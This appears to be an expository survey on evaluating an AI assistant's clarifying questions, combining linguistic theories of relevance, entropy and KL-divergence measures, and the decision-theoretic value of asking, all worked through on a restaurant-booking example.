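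This definition is strict because *every* answer that resolves the dependent question has to be informative. The question about John's clam allergy fails it, because learning that he has no allergy doesn't tell anyone what seafood he eats. An evaluator who only wants to weed out irrelevant questions can require just one informative answer. Łupkowski and Ginzburg say that other definitions could replace theirs.

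They classified 1,051 of these question pairs from the British National Corpus. Clarification requests were the most common, at 832 (79%), followed by 108 dependent questions (10%). The rest asked why the speaker wanted to know (41), avoided the question (26), answered it indirectly (22), asked how to answer it (16), or ignored it (6).

In conversations with a practical purpose, the order was reversed. In electronics tutorials, 28 of 45 replies were dependent questions and 10 were clarification requests. In conversations with travel agents, 7 of 8 were dependent questions and 1 was a clarification request. These samples are small, but the pattern makes sense. A travel agent who hears "How much is a flight to Boston?" probably understands the question but can't answer it without a date.

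In the tutorials, 96% of dependent questions got an answer, and so did 96% of the questions that prompted them. In the British National Corpus, these figures were only 77% and 63%. An evaluator could measure the same two rates in an assistant's transcripts, although a user may abandon a request for reasons unrelated to the assistant's question.

Some replies ask how to answer the question. One speaker, asked what happened in her group, says, "do you want me to go through every point?" An AI assistant asks the same kind of question when it offers a choice between a short summary and a full report. The evaluator can treat the format of the result as one more open parameter of the request.

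People don't always agree on these categories. Łupkowski and Ginzburg had five annotators label 100 pairs. All five chose the same category for only 51 pairs, and the kappa for their overall agreement was 0.64. In one case, a parent asks what a fireman does with his axe and the child asks where the axe is. Two annotators called this a dependent question, two thought the child was ignoring the parent, and one thought the child was avoiding the question.

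Much of what AI researchers call clarification consists of dependent questions. In *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (Gervits, Roque and colleagues, 2021), 22 people controlled a robot on a virtual spacecraft to put away six tools with made-up names, and could text questions to a commander. The paper's list of "clarification types" includes "Which one is that?", which is about the commander's words, but also "What's next?" and "How do I open lockers?" Someone can ask how to open a locker after understanding everything the commander has said.

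The same is true of the trivia problems from which Toles and colleagues deleted a fact. Every word of the problem about Terry Riley was clear, and the model lacked only his birth date. AM-Bench also counts questions about anything the task needs, which covers far more than the meaning of the instructions. Other AI research studies clarification requests in the linguists' sense, for example when an assistant must find out what a user means by the "richest" club.

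This difference in usage affects comparisons between people and AI systems. Clarification requests make up 4–6% of turns in human conversation, but those figures leave out most of the dependent questions. An assistant that uses 10% of its turns for clarifying questions therefore isn't necessarily asking too much.

### How specific the question should be

A clarifying question can ask about the right thing and still be badly phrased. The best evidence on how people phrase such questions comes from *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015). The researchers recorded informal conversations between family and friends in 12 languages from 8 language families, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours, they found 2,053 cases in which one person signaled a problem with what another had said, about one every 1.4 minutes.

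All 12 languages had the same three basic ways of doing this, which together made up about 92% of cases:

- An *open request*, such as "Huh?", doesn't identify the problem.
- A *restricted request*, such as "Who?", asks about a particular part of what the person said.
- A *restricted offer*, such as "She had a boy?", suggests an interpretation for the other person to confirm.

Dingemanse and colleagues found that people tend to choose the most specific form they can. They estimated a 39% chance that someone would use an open request under ordinary conditions, 78% if there had been noise, and 76% if people had talked over each other or the listener had been busy with something else. If an open request hadn't solved the problem, the chance that the next attempt would also be open was 17%.

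This is somewhat surprising, because "Huh?" is the easiest thing to say. Open requests averaged about 4 characters and restricted offers 13. More specific questions took the asker more effort but let the other person reply more briefly. Dingemanse and colleagues see an element of altruism in this. However, recordings can't show what else a person could have asked, so the idea that people are as specific as possible is only inferred from when they say "Huh?" and when they don't.

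An evaluator can turn this into a test of form by checking whether the assistant could have asked a more specific question, given what it knew. Suppose the assistant can see that the user belongs to a sales team and a design team. "What do you mean?" fails the test because it doesn't identify which part of the request is unclear. "Which team do you mean?" is better, but leaves out the names the assistant already has. "Which team, sales or design?" passes. If the records suggest that the user nearly always books for the sales team, "For the sales team?" may be better still, since the user can answer with a yes.

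The test depends on what the assistant knows. If it has no information about the user's teams, "Which team do you mean?" is the most specific question it can ask, and "sales or design?" would be a guess that might confuse the user. The people controlling the robot were in a similar position because they had never seen the tools before. Only 15% of their utterances were yes/no questions, while about half were what, where, which or how questions. Gervits and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar objects.

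A question can be specific without being relevant. "Would you like a window table or a booth?" offers clear options but doesn't help with the booking. "What do you mean?" might be a clumsy response to a real ambiguity. Evaluators should therefore score a question's form separately from its relevance.

### When the categories blur

Benotti and Blackburn doubt that clarification requests really differ from questions about a task. They point out that researchers usually count "The red or the blue jacket?" as a clarification request but not "Do I take the stairs up or down?" In both cases someone has received an instruction and can't carry it out without knowing more.

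Benotti and Blackburn propose testing whether the question could follow a sign of understanding. An earlier version of the test, by Malte Gabsdil, used the word "OK". If someone says there are only two people in the class, "OK, two people?" is an odd reply, so "Two people?" is a clarification request. If a sergeant reports an accident, the lieutenant can reply "OK. Who is hurt?", so "Who is hurt?" is not a clarification request. But "OK" can mean "I heard you" as well as "I'll do it", so for instructions Benotti and Blackburn replace it with "OK, I did it". If the question no longer makes sense after that, it was asking to clarify the instruction.

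Under this test, "Is that six people or ten?" is a clarification of the restaurant request, because it would be strange for the assistant to say "OK, I've booked the table. Is that six people or ten?" The question "How long has the team worked together?" isn't a clarification, since the assistant could easily ask it after making the booking.

Benotti and Blackburn applied their method to a collection of virtual-world dialogues like the one in their earlier work. Clarification requests made up 6.5% of the turns, and more than half of them were about the intended action (the paper gives both 65% and 53%). In their comparison of earlier studies, the share was 2% for everyday conversation and 22% for building a plane. Two annotators agreed well on the virtual-world dialogues (kappa 0.84).

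Their objection is a good one for many software tasks and for physical tasks, where a listener often has to understand an instruction and work out how to follow it at the same time. But software often lets an assistant act provisionally and ask afterwards. "I've drafted the invitation. Should it be more formal?" makes sense, even though the question is about how to carry out the instruction. The test works best when the action is hard to undo.

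Treating every question about the intended action as one kind also hides differences. *Clarification Requests at the Level of Uptake* discusses two questions from the plane-building dialogues that Rodríguez and Schlangen had put in this category. In one, a builder told to put some parts in between others asks "in between how?" and seems willing to do it. In the other, a builder says that one part is below another, and the instructor asks "why below?", which seems to question whether the part belongs there. An assistant that asks how to do something needs a detail, while one that asks why may suspect the user has made a mistake.

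An evaluator needs to decide which test to apply, not which definition of clarification is correct. Some questions can pass more than one test. For instance, "Which team do you mean?" is about the user's words, but the answer can also tell the AI how many people are dining.

### Sorting the restaurant questions

The evaluator can sort a clarifying question by asking two things about it. Does it concern the form, meaning or purpose of something the user said? And would the answer tell the assistant something about how to carry out the request? If the answer to the first is yes, the evaluator should check that the user's words were really unclear. If only the second applies, the evaluator should check that the task really depends on the missing detail. For the five restaurant questions, this gives:

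| Question | What it asks about | Kind | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "Is that six people or ten?" | A number the user didn't give | Dependent question | Does the booking depend on the number? |
| (b) "Do you mean this coming Friday or the one after?" | What "this Friday" refers to | Clarification request about meaning | Could the user have meant either date? |
| (c) "Would you like a window table or a booth?" | The user's seating preference | Neither, because the restaurant assigns the seats | Can the assistant request a particular table after all? |
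| (d) "Which team do you mean?" | What "my team" refers to | Clarification request about meaning, and a dependent question if the assistant knows the team sizes | Does the user have more than one team? |
| (e) "How long has the team worked together?" | The team's history | Neither | Does anything in the common ground connect this to the booking? |

The classification can change with the context. If the restaurant let customers choose their seats, (c) would be a dependent question like (a). If the user had said the dinner was for the team's anniversary and asked the assistant to put the number of years on a cake, (e) would also be a dependent question.

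## Testing whether the answer would bear on the request

After writing down the question under discussion and sorting the assistant's question by kind, the evaluator can check whether an answer would help. This test is for questions about facts the task depends on, such as "How many people are coming?" A clarification request such as "Which Peter?" is relevant as long as the user's words were unclear.

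### Turning Roberts's definition into a test

Roberts counts a statement as relevant if it gives at least a partial answer to the question under discussion, and a question as relevant if it belongs to a strategy for answering that question. Under her rule for the stack of questions, this means that a complete answer to the new question, combined with the common ground, must rule out at least one answer to the larger one.

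An evaluator can apply this in three steps:

1. List the possible answers to the question under discussion.
2. List the possible answers to the assistant's question.
3. Add each answer from step 2 to what is already known, and check whether it rules out anything listed in step 1.

For the restaurant request, step 1 gives four possible bookings, because the table could be for six or ten people and for either of two Fridays. Answering "six" or "ten" rules out two of these bookings, and so does each answer to the question about the date. "A window table" and "a booth" rule out none, since the restaurant assigns the seats. "Three years" doesn't rule out any either.

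Step 2 should include only answers to what the assistant asked, because users often volunteer more. If the assistant asks how long the team has worked together, the user might reply, "Ever since the six of us started the company." The assistant learns the team's size by luck, but its question was still irrelevant because the length of time alone would not have helped with the booking.

The result of step 3 depends on what is already known. *Non-resolving responses to polar questions* (Agha and Warstadt, 2020) gives the example of someone who asks "Who ate the cookies?" and is told "Jane ate the cake." The reply is normally irrelevant, but it becomes relevant if everyone knows that Jane will eat only one dessert. Roberts's definition refers to the common ground, which contains only shared information. For a clarifying question, the evaluator should also count what the assistant alone knows,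 because the assistant will use the answer. "Which team do you mean?" helps if the assistant can see that sales has six members and design has ten, whether or not the user knows this.

Agha and Warstadt also describe a check from Jonathan Ginzburg that is quicker than making lists. If someone asks when the train is leaving and Jill says "In a short while", we can truthfully report that she provided information *about* when the train is leaving, but we can't if she says "I haven't got a clue". An evaluator could similarly consider whether the user's answer would give the assistant information about what to book. This check relies on the evaluator's intuition, which is least reliable in difficult cases.

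### When only one answer would help

Roberts's example about John and seafood raises the issue of how many of a question's possible answers have to help. If someone asks "Isn't John allergic to clams?", "Yes, he is" rules out every answer to the larger question that includes clams, while "No, he isn't" rules out none.

Roberts's rule requires every complete answer to help, so the allergy question seems to fail. She solves this with the unstated bridging question about John's reasons for not eating clams. "No, he isn't" partly answers that question by ruling out one reason. If people eat whatever they have no reason to avoid, someone who knew all of John's reasons would also know whether he eats clams, so answering the bridging question helps answer the larger one.

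This solution works only if each question has to help answer only the one directly beneath it, but Roberts's formal rule compares a new question with *every* question beneath it. Even with a bridging question in between, "No, he isn't" doesn't rule out any answer about what seafood John eats. Taken literally, the rule still excludes a natural question.

Checking only neighboring questions makes the test too easy, because a series of small steps can connect almost any question to the booking. Requiring each link to be supported by the common ground blocks some of these chains, but a simpler safeguard is to ignore the intermediate steps and check whether any answer to the assistant's question, together with everything already known, rules out a possible booking. For example, no answer to the question of how long the team has worked together rules one out.

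The allergy question passes this check without a bridge, because "Yes, he is" rules out some answers about seafood. Roberts states the condition in this weaker form in a later manuscript, *Agreeing and Assessing* (2017), where a question is relevant if it has an answer that at least partly answers the question under discussion. This version suits an evaluator better, since many sensible questions check for an exception. For example, a yes to "Does anyone use a wheelchair?" rules out an upstairs room, but a no may change nothing.

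A drawback of the weaker test is that a question can pass because of one very unlikely answer. Even if there were only a one in a thousand chance that the user meant the later Friday, a question about the date would pass as easily as one about the number of people.

### Replies that leave every answer open

Agha and Warstadt found that Roberts's definition also excludes many natural replies to yes/no questions. A yes/no question has only two answers, so a reply that rules one out establishes the other. Under Roberts's definition, any reply that doesn't settle the question is therefore irrelevant. This excludes "If it rains" as a reply to "Should we cancel the picnic?", "She might have" as a reply to "Did Lucy win the race?", and "Or Lollapalooza" as a reply to "Is John going to Coachella?"

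Agha and Warstadt propose counting a reply as relevant if it is *reductive*, meaning that either the reply or its denial rules out an answer. Denying "We'll cancel if it rains" amounts to saying that it will rain and the picnic will go ahead, which settles the question. Denying that John is going to Coachella or Lollapalooza means he isn't going to Coachella. By contrast, neither "Mary is going to a conference" nor its denial gives any information about John's plans. The idea is that a statement is worth bringing up if finding out whether it is true could settle the question.

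They extend this to follow-up questions. Suppose someone asks "Does Sam have any pets?" and another person adds "Does she have a dog?" A "yes" settles the first question, but a "no" leaves open whether Sam has a cat. Under Roberts's original rule, a yes/no question could follow another only if the two were equivalent. Under the revised rule, every answer to the follow-up has to be reductive. "She doesn't have a dog" is reductive because its negation, "She has a dog", would settle the first question.

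For a yes/no clarifying question, the reductive version amounts to requiring at least one helpful answer. "No" is the denial of "yes", so if either answer rules something out, both are reductive. The reductive version can be stricter when a question has more than two answers, because it checks each answer against its own denial. An evaluator can use the simpler version, which requires only one helpful answer. This matches the definition that a question is irrelevant if no answer to it would be useful.

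The reductive definition accepts some replies it shouldn't. The reply that Jane went or there is life on Mars counts as a reductive answer to "Did Jane go to Lollapalooza?", because denying it means denying that she went. Roberts's definition has a similar problem, since it accepts "Yes, and there's life on Mars." Agha and Warstadt therefore also require a reply to correspond exactly to one or more answers to some question on the stack.

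A clarifying question can have the same problem when it asks about two things at once. "How many people are coming, and how long have you worked together?" passes the test because a complete answer includes the number of people. The evaluator should split a question like this and test each part separately.

Neither definition covers replies that make an answer more or less likely without ruling any out. "It's cloudy" is a relevant reply to "Is it going to rain?", although it can be cloudy without raining. An assistant might ask a question that gets such replies, such as "Is this the monthly team dinner?" Suppose ten people come to 90% of the monthly dinners and six people come to 90% of the others. Either a "yes" or a "no" would make one of these numbers much more likely than the other without ruling out either.

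### Measuring how much an answer helps

To give credit for changes in the odds, we need a graded measure of relevance. Two common ones are based on entropy, which Srikanth and colleagues used to measure disagreement over what a question meant. Here, the entropy H(Q) measures uncertainty about the question under discussion, Q, and is calculated from the probabilities of its possible answers. If Q has two possible answers, H(Q) is 1 bit when they are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when their probabilities are 90% and 10%.

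*Entropy reduction* is the fall in uncertainty when someone learns a: H(Q) − H(Q given a). *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities have moved:

KL = Σ P(q given a) × log₂ [P(q given a) / P(q)], summing over the possible answers q.

Warstadt and Agha (2022), in *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse*, illustrate the difference with a race between Admiral and Barney, where the question is whether Admiral will win. Their examples give the following values in bits:

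| News | Admiral's chance before | Admiral's chance after | Entropy reduction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiral takes a huge lead | 50% | 99% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Barney catches up at the finish | 99% | 50% | −0.92 | 2.33 |
| Barney takes a 50-meter lead | 80% | 20% | 0 | 1.20 |
| Admiral wins | 80% | 100% | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| The announcer names the sponsor | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |

Entropy reduction and KL divergence both give odd results. When Barney takes the lead, the favorite changes, but entropy reduction is zero because the listener is exactly as uncertain as before. KL divergence is higher for that news than for the final result, even though only the final result settles who won.

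### What people rated as helpful

Warstadt and Agha tested these measures against people's judgments. They wrote ten yes/no questions and gave each one three contexts and five replies, making 150 short dialogues. The contexts made "yes" seem unlikely, possible or likely. In one set, the participant is a burglar watching a house with an accomplice, and the question is "Is there anyone inside the house?" The five types of reply were:

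- *Exhaustive*: "The whole family is inside the house."
- *High certainty*: "I heard voices coming from inside."
- *Low certainty*: "There's a light on."
- *Reductive*: "If there are cars in the driveway."
- *Non-answer*: "The house has two entrances."

One group of participants estimated the probability of "yes" before the reply, a second group estimated it after the reply, and a third rated how helpful the reply was. All of them used a slider from 0 to 1, and three people made each judgment. The researchers calculated entropy reduction and KL divergence from the two sets of probabilities and compared them with the helpfulness ratings. They stretched the ends of the scale because people tend to avoid the ends of a slider.

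Of 147 submissions, 105 passed at least four of the five attention and comprehension checks, and the researchers dropped two of these because they came from repeat participants. They also removed 32 of the 150 dialogues, leaving 118, because participants disagreed so much that their highest and lowest judgments of the same kind were more than 0.75 apart.

If relevance were all-or-nothing, the ratings should have formed two clusters. Exhaustive replies scored high and non-answers low, but ratings for the other replies covered the whole scale. High-certainty replies were rated more helpful than low-certainty ones, although neither kind rules out an answer. High-certainty replies were also rated more helpful on average than reductive replies, so the 2020 revision doesn't explain the ratings either. Warstadt and Agha consider this decisive evidence against the all-or-nothing theory.

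Another possible explanation is that people were unsure about a property that is really all-or-nothing. Koev (2023), in *Gradient at-issueness versus uncertainty about binary at-issueness*, discusses this alternative for a related property, whether part of a remark is its main point. *Understanding gradience*, a course on modeling such judgments, lists uncertainty about the question under discussion as a possible source of graded ratings. That source seems less likely here because the dialogues stated the question explicitly. In any case, an evaluator would need a way to record intermediate cases.

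The experiment supports graded relevance much better than it supports either measure. These were the rank correlations with helpfulness, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship:

| Measure | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" after the reply | 0.57 |
| Difference between the probabilities before and after | 0.54 |
| KL divergence | 0.37 |
| Entropy reduction | 0.34 |

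The two simple measures did better than the two from information theory. But every reply was written to make "yes" more likely or leave its probability unchanged, which favors a measure that uses only the final probability of "yes". That measure would probably have done much worse with replies that made "no" more likely. It also has no obvious equivalent for a question like "Six or ten?"

Individual dialogues help explain the weak correlations. The KL scores below are on the study's scale, which runs from 0 to 1:

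| Question and reply | Before | After | KL score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is any cake left? Three slices are. | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Is anyone in the house? The accomplice heard voices. | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Did Tony buy Ethan a cookbook? He recently asked for cookbook recommendations. | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Is anyone in the house? Someone is if there are two cars in the driveway. | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
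| Is Maria from Madrid? She is from Madrid or Moscow. | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

The voices made the burglar less certain, so entropy reduction was negative (−0.43), but people found the reply very helpful. KL divergence handles this case well but does badly with the cookbook, where the reply mostly confirmed what people already suspected. The reply about the driveway also moved the probabilities only slightly, but it told the burglar where to look. Warstadt and Agha suggest that the reply about Maria may have made people surer of their estimate without changing it much.

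Context explained only 0.2% of the variation in helpfulness ratings, while the type of reply explained 78%, even though context strongly affected how likely people thought "yes" was beforehand. People seem to have judged the strength of the evidence and largely ignored how much they already knew. If they judge clarifying questions the same way, they may rate a question about a date that is 95% certain as highly as one about a number that is equally likely to be six or ten.

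That is only an inference, because the experiment tested answers to yes/no questions, not clarifying questions. Its participants had also already seen the reply they were rating, while an evaluator has to judge a question's relevance before knowing how the user would answer.

### Where to draw the line

If relevance comes in degrees, an evaluator who wants a yes-or-no verdict needs a cut-off. In *Representing Relevance*, Hartzell (2025) proposes a measure of relevance and a way to set the cut-off. He starts with six conditions that he thinks any such measure should meet. For example, a rise in probability from 0.05 to 0.1 should represent as much information as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, because both double the probability. The order in which people receive evidence shouldn't affect the total, and a shift should count equally in either direction.

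Hartzell proves that only one formula meets all six conditions. It adds the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones to the KL divergence in the other direction:

R = Σ [x × log(x/y) + y × log(y/x)], where x is an answer's probability before the remark and y is its probability afterwards.

In his example, two doctors think there is a 50% chance that a patient has a certain gene, and a blood test raises their estimate to 90%, which makes R about 1.27 bits. The result is relevant if R is above a cut-off, which is lower when the stakes are higher. A change of one percentage point in the chance of bad weather might matter to people about to climb Everest but not to people planning a birthday party.

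R is of limited use for judging clarifying questions. Hartzell applies it only to statements and keeps Roberts's definition for questions. He also keeps Roberts's definition for statements that completely rule out an answer, because R becomes infinite in those cases. Most replies to clarifying questions, such as "six", do rule something out.

R also has the same problem with confirmation as KL divergence. It is about 0.07 bits for the reply about cookbook recommendations and about 1.66 bits for the one about the voices in the house, although people rated the two almost equally helpful. A low enough cut-off would accept both, but R would still be a poor way to rank them.

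In *Agreeing and Assessing*, Roberts sketches a change that would cover questions. A question would be relevant if any complete answer to it gave information about how likely some answer to the larger question is. "Is this the monthly team dinner?" would pass. She is cautious about this change because a more restrictive notion of relevance makes stronger predictions. Evaluators have a similar reason for caution, since a test that nearly every question passes can't help them identify the irrelevant ones.

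### Scoring a question before the user answers

An evaluator can score a question by averaging over the answers the user might give. The *information gain* of a question is the expected fall in entropy:

Information gain = H(Q) − Σ P(a) × H(Q given a), summing over the possible answers a.

Suppose the booking is equally likely to be for the monthly team dinner or for something else. The assistant starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the number of people. Either answer leaves it 90% sure of one number, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, about half what it would gain by asking for the number directly.

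Averaging also removes the disagreement between entropy reduction and KL divergence. Take the question about which Friday the user means, when the assistant is 95% sure that it is the coming one:

| Answer | Probability | Entropy reduction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| This coming Friday | 95% | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| The Friday after | 5% | 0.29 | 4.32 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.29 | 0.29 |

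The averages are always equal if the assistant updates its probabilities correctly, so an evaluator who scores questions in advance doesn't have to choose between the two measures. The average information gain is also never negative, even though an individual answer may increase uncertainty.

Warstadt and Agha follow van Rooij in suggesting the same quantity, which they call *mutual information*, as a measure of how relevant one question is to another. It is zero if the answers to the two questions are independent. They describe this use as untested. In *Measuring Questions*, Knuth derives a similar measure mathematically by showing that a generalized form of entropy can express how far one question answers another. The derivation supports the formula's consistency but doesn't show that the formula matches people's judgments.

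There is some evidence that choosing questions by information gain works in practice. *Open-domain clarification question generation without question examples* (White, Poesia and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that tries to identify which of several images another player has been assigned. The program turns image captions into yes/no questions, predicts how the player would answer each question if assigned each image, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In simulated games, it did better than a version that chose questions at random.

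With human players and ten images, the program picked the right one 75.5% of the time after an average of 6.4 questions, compared with 10% for guessing. In a version closer to clarification, players first described their image, one of 25. The program was right 58.5% of the time from the description alone and 75.0% after an average of 7.2 further questions. The human games didn't test other ways of choosing questions, so the evidence for choosing them by information gain comes from the simulations. The game also suits the measure unusually well because its only goal is to identify the image. Anything that helps distinguish the images is therefore useful, and players lose nothing by answering more questions.

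### The restaurant questions in bits

In the restaurant example, the number of people accounts for 1 bit of uncertainty and the date for 0.29. If the two are independent, the assistant starts with 1.29 bits of uncertainty about the booking. The table compares this with a broader question under discussion, "What would the user like?":

| Question | Could an answer rule out a booking? | Bits about the booking | Bits about what the user would like |
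|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "Is that six people or ten?" | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (b) "Do you mean this coming Friday or the one after?" | Yes | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| (c) "Would you like a window table or a booth?" | No | 0 | 1 |
| (d) "Which team do you mean?" | Yes, if the assistant knows the team sizes | 1 if the user is equally likely to mean a team of six or a team of ten | The same |
| (e) "How long has the team worked together?" | No | 0 | 0 |

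Asking the seating question yields one bit of information about what the user would like, as much as asking for the number of people would, but none about the booking. An evaluator who measures information gain without first deciding what the information should be about will reward assistants for collecting preferences they can't use.

The zero for (e) is also slightly artificial, because older teams might tend to be larger. Suppose that half of all teams are older than five years, and that 55% of these have ten members, compared with 45% of the newer ones. Asking whether the team is older than five years would then provide about 0.007 bits of information about its size. Almost any two facts are related this much, so an evaluator shouldn't count every question that scores above zero as relevant. When no answer would rule anything out, it makes sense to call a question relevant only if an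 answer would noticeably change the odds.

A graded score's main advantage is that it separates questions that all pass the simpler test. By this measure, asking about the date resolves less than a third as much uncertainty as asking about the number of people. The score also gives credit to questions like the one about the monthly dinner. But scores are only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute them. If the chance that the user means the later Friday is 20% instead of 5%, the date question resolves 0.72 bits instead of 0.29. Evaluators rarely know such probabilities precisely, so small differences between scores probably don't mean much.

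A score based only on possible bookings can also miss answers that help indirectly. If the assistant asks how many people are coming, the user might reply "It's in the calendar invitation." An assistant that can open the calendar now knows where to find the number, even though the reply doesn't rule out six or ten. People rated a similar reply, the one about the cars in the driveway, as very helpful. The evaluator should therefore count what the assistant could look up after hearing the answer.

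Information gain counts every bit equally, whatever the person wants to do with it. Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins, in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, give the example of a customer who asks a barista "Do you have iced tea?" when the café has run out. "No" removes all the uncertainty about iced tea, but a good barista would add that there is iced coffee. Mentioning iced coffee adds no bits about the customer's question, but it helps them choose a drink.

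## Testing whether the answer would change what the assistant does

A booking assistant asks how many people are coming so that it can reserve the right table. If it would reserve the same table for any answer, the question is pointless, no matter how much the assistant might learn from it.

### Questions that help with decisions

Robert van Rooij built a theory of questions on this idea. In *Questioning to resolve decision problems* (2003), published under the name van Rooy, he argues that people ask for particular information because it helps them choose what to do. He calculates how much the information would help using a method from statistics that researchers use to decide whether an experiment is worth running.

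The calculation starts from the asker's decision problem. Let a₀ be the action that looks best before asking. An answer is valuable if it lets the asker do better than they would by sticking with a₀:

Value of an answer = max EU(a, given the answer) − EU(a₀, given the answer)

"Max" means the expected utility of the best action once the answer is known. The asker can't know the answer in advance, so the value of a question is an average over the possible answers:

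Value of a question = Σ P(answer) × value of that answer

For "Is that six people or ten?", the steps are:

1. Booking for ten has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and booking for six has 0.5. Without asking, the assistant should book for ten.
2. If the user says "six", the assistant switches to the smaller table. This raises the utility from 0.8 to 1, so the answer is worth 0.2.
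3. If the user says "ten", the assistant does what it would have done anyway, so the answer is worth 0.
4. The question is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

The value is modest because booking for ten is a fairly safe guess. It can never be negative, and it is zero when no answer would change the assistant's action.

The value of a single answer can be misleading. In *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, Benz (2004) imagines someone who thinks the station probably sells Italian newspapers and the palace might, and so plans to go to the station. The formula gives "At the station" no value because it doesn't change the plan, yet it is as good a reply as "At the palace." Benz objects that the model contains only one decision-maker, the person asking. This objection matters less for clarifying questions, because the evaluator wants to know whether the assistant had a good reason to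 ask. But the evaluator should score the question rather than the answer the user happened to give.

Benz also points out that the formula doesn't specify whose probabilities it uses. For a clarifying question, the probabilities should be those the assistant could reasonably have held when it asked. The utilities should be the user's, since the user has to live with the booking.

If asking takes no effort, a more detailed question is at least as useful as one whose answer it would also provide, but it may be no more useful. Linglib's *Van Rooy (2003)*, a version of the theory written for a proof checker, includes a proof that extra detail adds nothing once every answer identifies the best action. Someone who wants an Italian newspaper needs to know of only one shop that sells it, and an assistant that knows ten people are coming gains nothing from learning their names. When two questions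 are equally useful, van Rooy prefers the less detailed one.

### When value and information gain agree

In some special cases, the value of a question matches its information gain. Van Rooy's *Utility, informativity and protocols* gives the example of a weather forecaster whose only job is to announce probabilities, and whose reward depends on the logarithm of the probability they gave to the weather that actually occurs. The statistician José Bernardo had shown that under this kind of reward, forecasters do best by reporting their probabilities honestly. The reward also makes the value of any question proportional to its information gain. This case rarely applies to an assistant, because few users want only a report of how sure it is.

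Van Rooij describes another case, in which someone pays a fixed fee per question and keeps asking until they know the answer. This resembles Twenty Questions. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible, so it makes sense to choose the ones that remove the most uncertainty.

The two measures can rank questions differently if the assistant has to act after asking only one. Suppose the user could mean any of eight restaurants, all equally likely, and only a booking at the right one has any value. "Is it one of these four?" provides 1 bit of information, while "Is it this one?" provides only 0.54. Yet either question raises the chance of booking the right restaurant from one in eight to one in four.

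Information gain and expected utility can also rank questions in opposite orders. Van Rooij gives an example with five actions, but his numbers don't support it, because the more valuable question also leaves less uncertainty (1.96 bits, against 2.05 for the other). The restaurant request is a better example. Asking "Is this the monthly team dinner?" has an information gain of 0.53 bits, compared with 0.29 for asking which Friday the user means. But the dinner question is worth slightly less in expected utility, 0.04 compared with 0.05. After a "yes", the assistant books for ten, as it would have done anyway. After a "no", it is 90% sure the party is six and books for six instead, which raises the expected utility from 0.82 to 0.90.

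Value also provides a natural cut-off for very weak evidence. Asking whether the team is older than five years provided only 0.007 bits about its size, and it was unclear whether that was enough to make the question relevant. The question's value is exactly zero, because the assistant would have to be at least 83% sure that the team has six members before booking for six, and no answer would make it that sure.

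A question can be valuable even if its answer gives no information about which action would turn out best. Van Rooij imagines John, who is in love with Mary and is deciding whether to go to a party. If she comes, he will be glad he went, and if she doesn't, he will wish he had stayed at home. Going has an expected utility of 3.5 and staying at home has 4. If John learns that Mary would return his feelings, the expected utility of going rises to 6, so he changes his mind, although he has learned nothing about whether she will be there. Evaluators should therefore consider questions about what is at stake as well as questions about the facts.

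### When a question costs more than it is worth

Van Rooy notes that seeking more information is never irrational *if it is free*. A clarifying question takes up the user's time, so the evaluator has to subtract a cost:

Net value = value of the question − cost of asking

A question is *over-asked* if its net value is negative when the assistant asks it. Suppose asking costs 0.07, on the scale where a correct booking is worth 1:

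| Question | Bits about the booking | Value | Net value | Should the assistant ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "Is that six people or ten?" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Yes |
| (b) "Do you mean this coming Friday or the one after?" | 0.29 | 0.05 | −0.02 | No |
| (b) if the user could lose a deposit | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.13 | Yes |
| (c) "Would you like a window table or a booth?" | 0 | 0 | −0.07 | No |
| (d) "Which team do you mean?" | 1, if the assistant knows the team sizes | 0.10 | 0.03 | Yes |
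| (e) "How long has the team worked together?" | 0 | 0 | −0.07 | No |

If the assistant books for this coming Friday without asking, the expected utility is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Knowing the date would raise it to 1, so the question is worth 0.05. With a deposit at stake, the expected utility of booking without asking falls to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−3) = 0.80, so the question is worth 0.20. The deposit doesn't change the information gain, because the user is still as likely to mean the later Friday.

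The answer to the seating question would not help the assistant decide what to do, even though it would provide one full bit of information about the user's preferences. The question about the date is relevant whether or not there is a deposit, but without one, the assistant doesn't need to ask it.

### When the user can correct a mistake

These values treat the assistant's first action as final, but many mistakes are easy to fix. Suppose the user sees the booking and can correct the number of people, which reduces the value of the outcome from 1 to 0.95. The assistant guesses right half the time, so acting first yields 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975. Asking first yields 1 − 0.07 = 0.93. The question about the number of people is now over-asked, although its wording and the assistant's uncertainty haven't changed.

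Acting first is better in this example because the user has to correct the assistant only if it is wrong, whereas a question always takes up their time. Asking first would be better only if the penalty for a correction were more than 0.14, twice the penalty for the question.

This also depends on users noticing mistakes. If the assistant books for ten and the user doesn't notice that the table is too big, the booking is worth 0.8. Acting first is still better if users notice at least 40% of these mistakes. But if the restaurant keeps the deposit after a booking for the wrong date, a correction comes too late. An evaluator should therefore check whether the user would have seen the result in time and could have undone it.

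### Whether people ask when it is worthwhile

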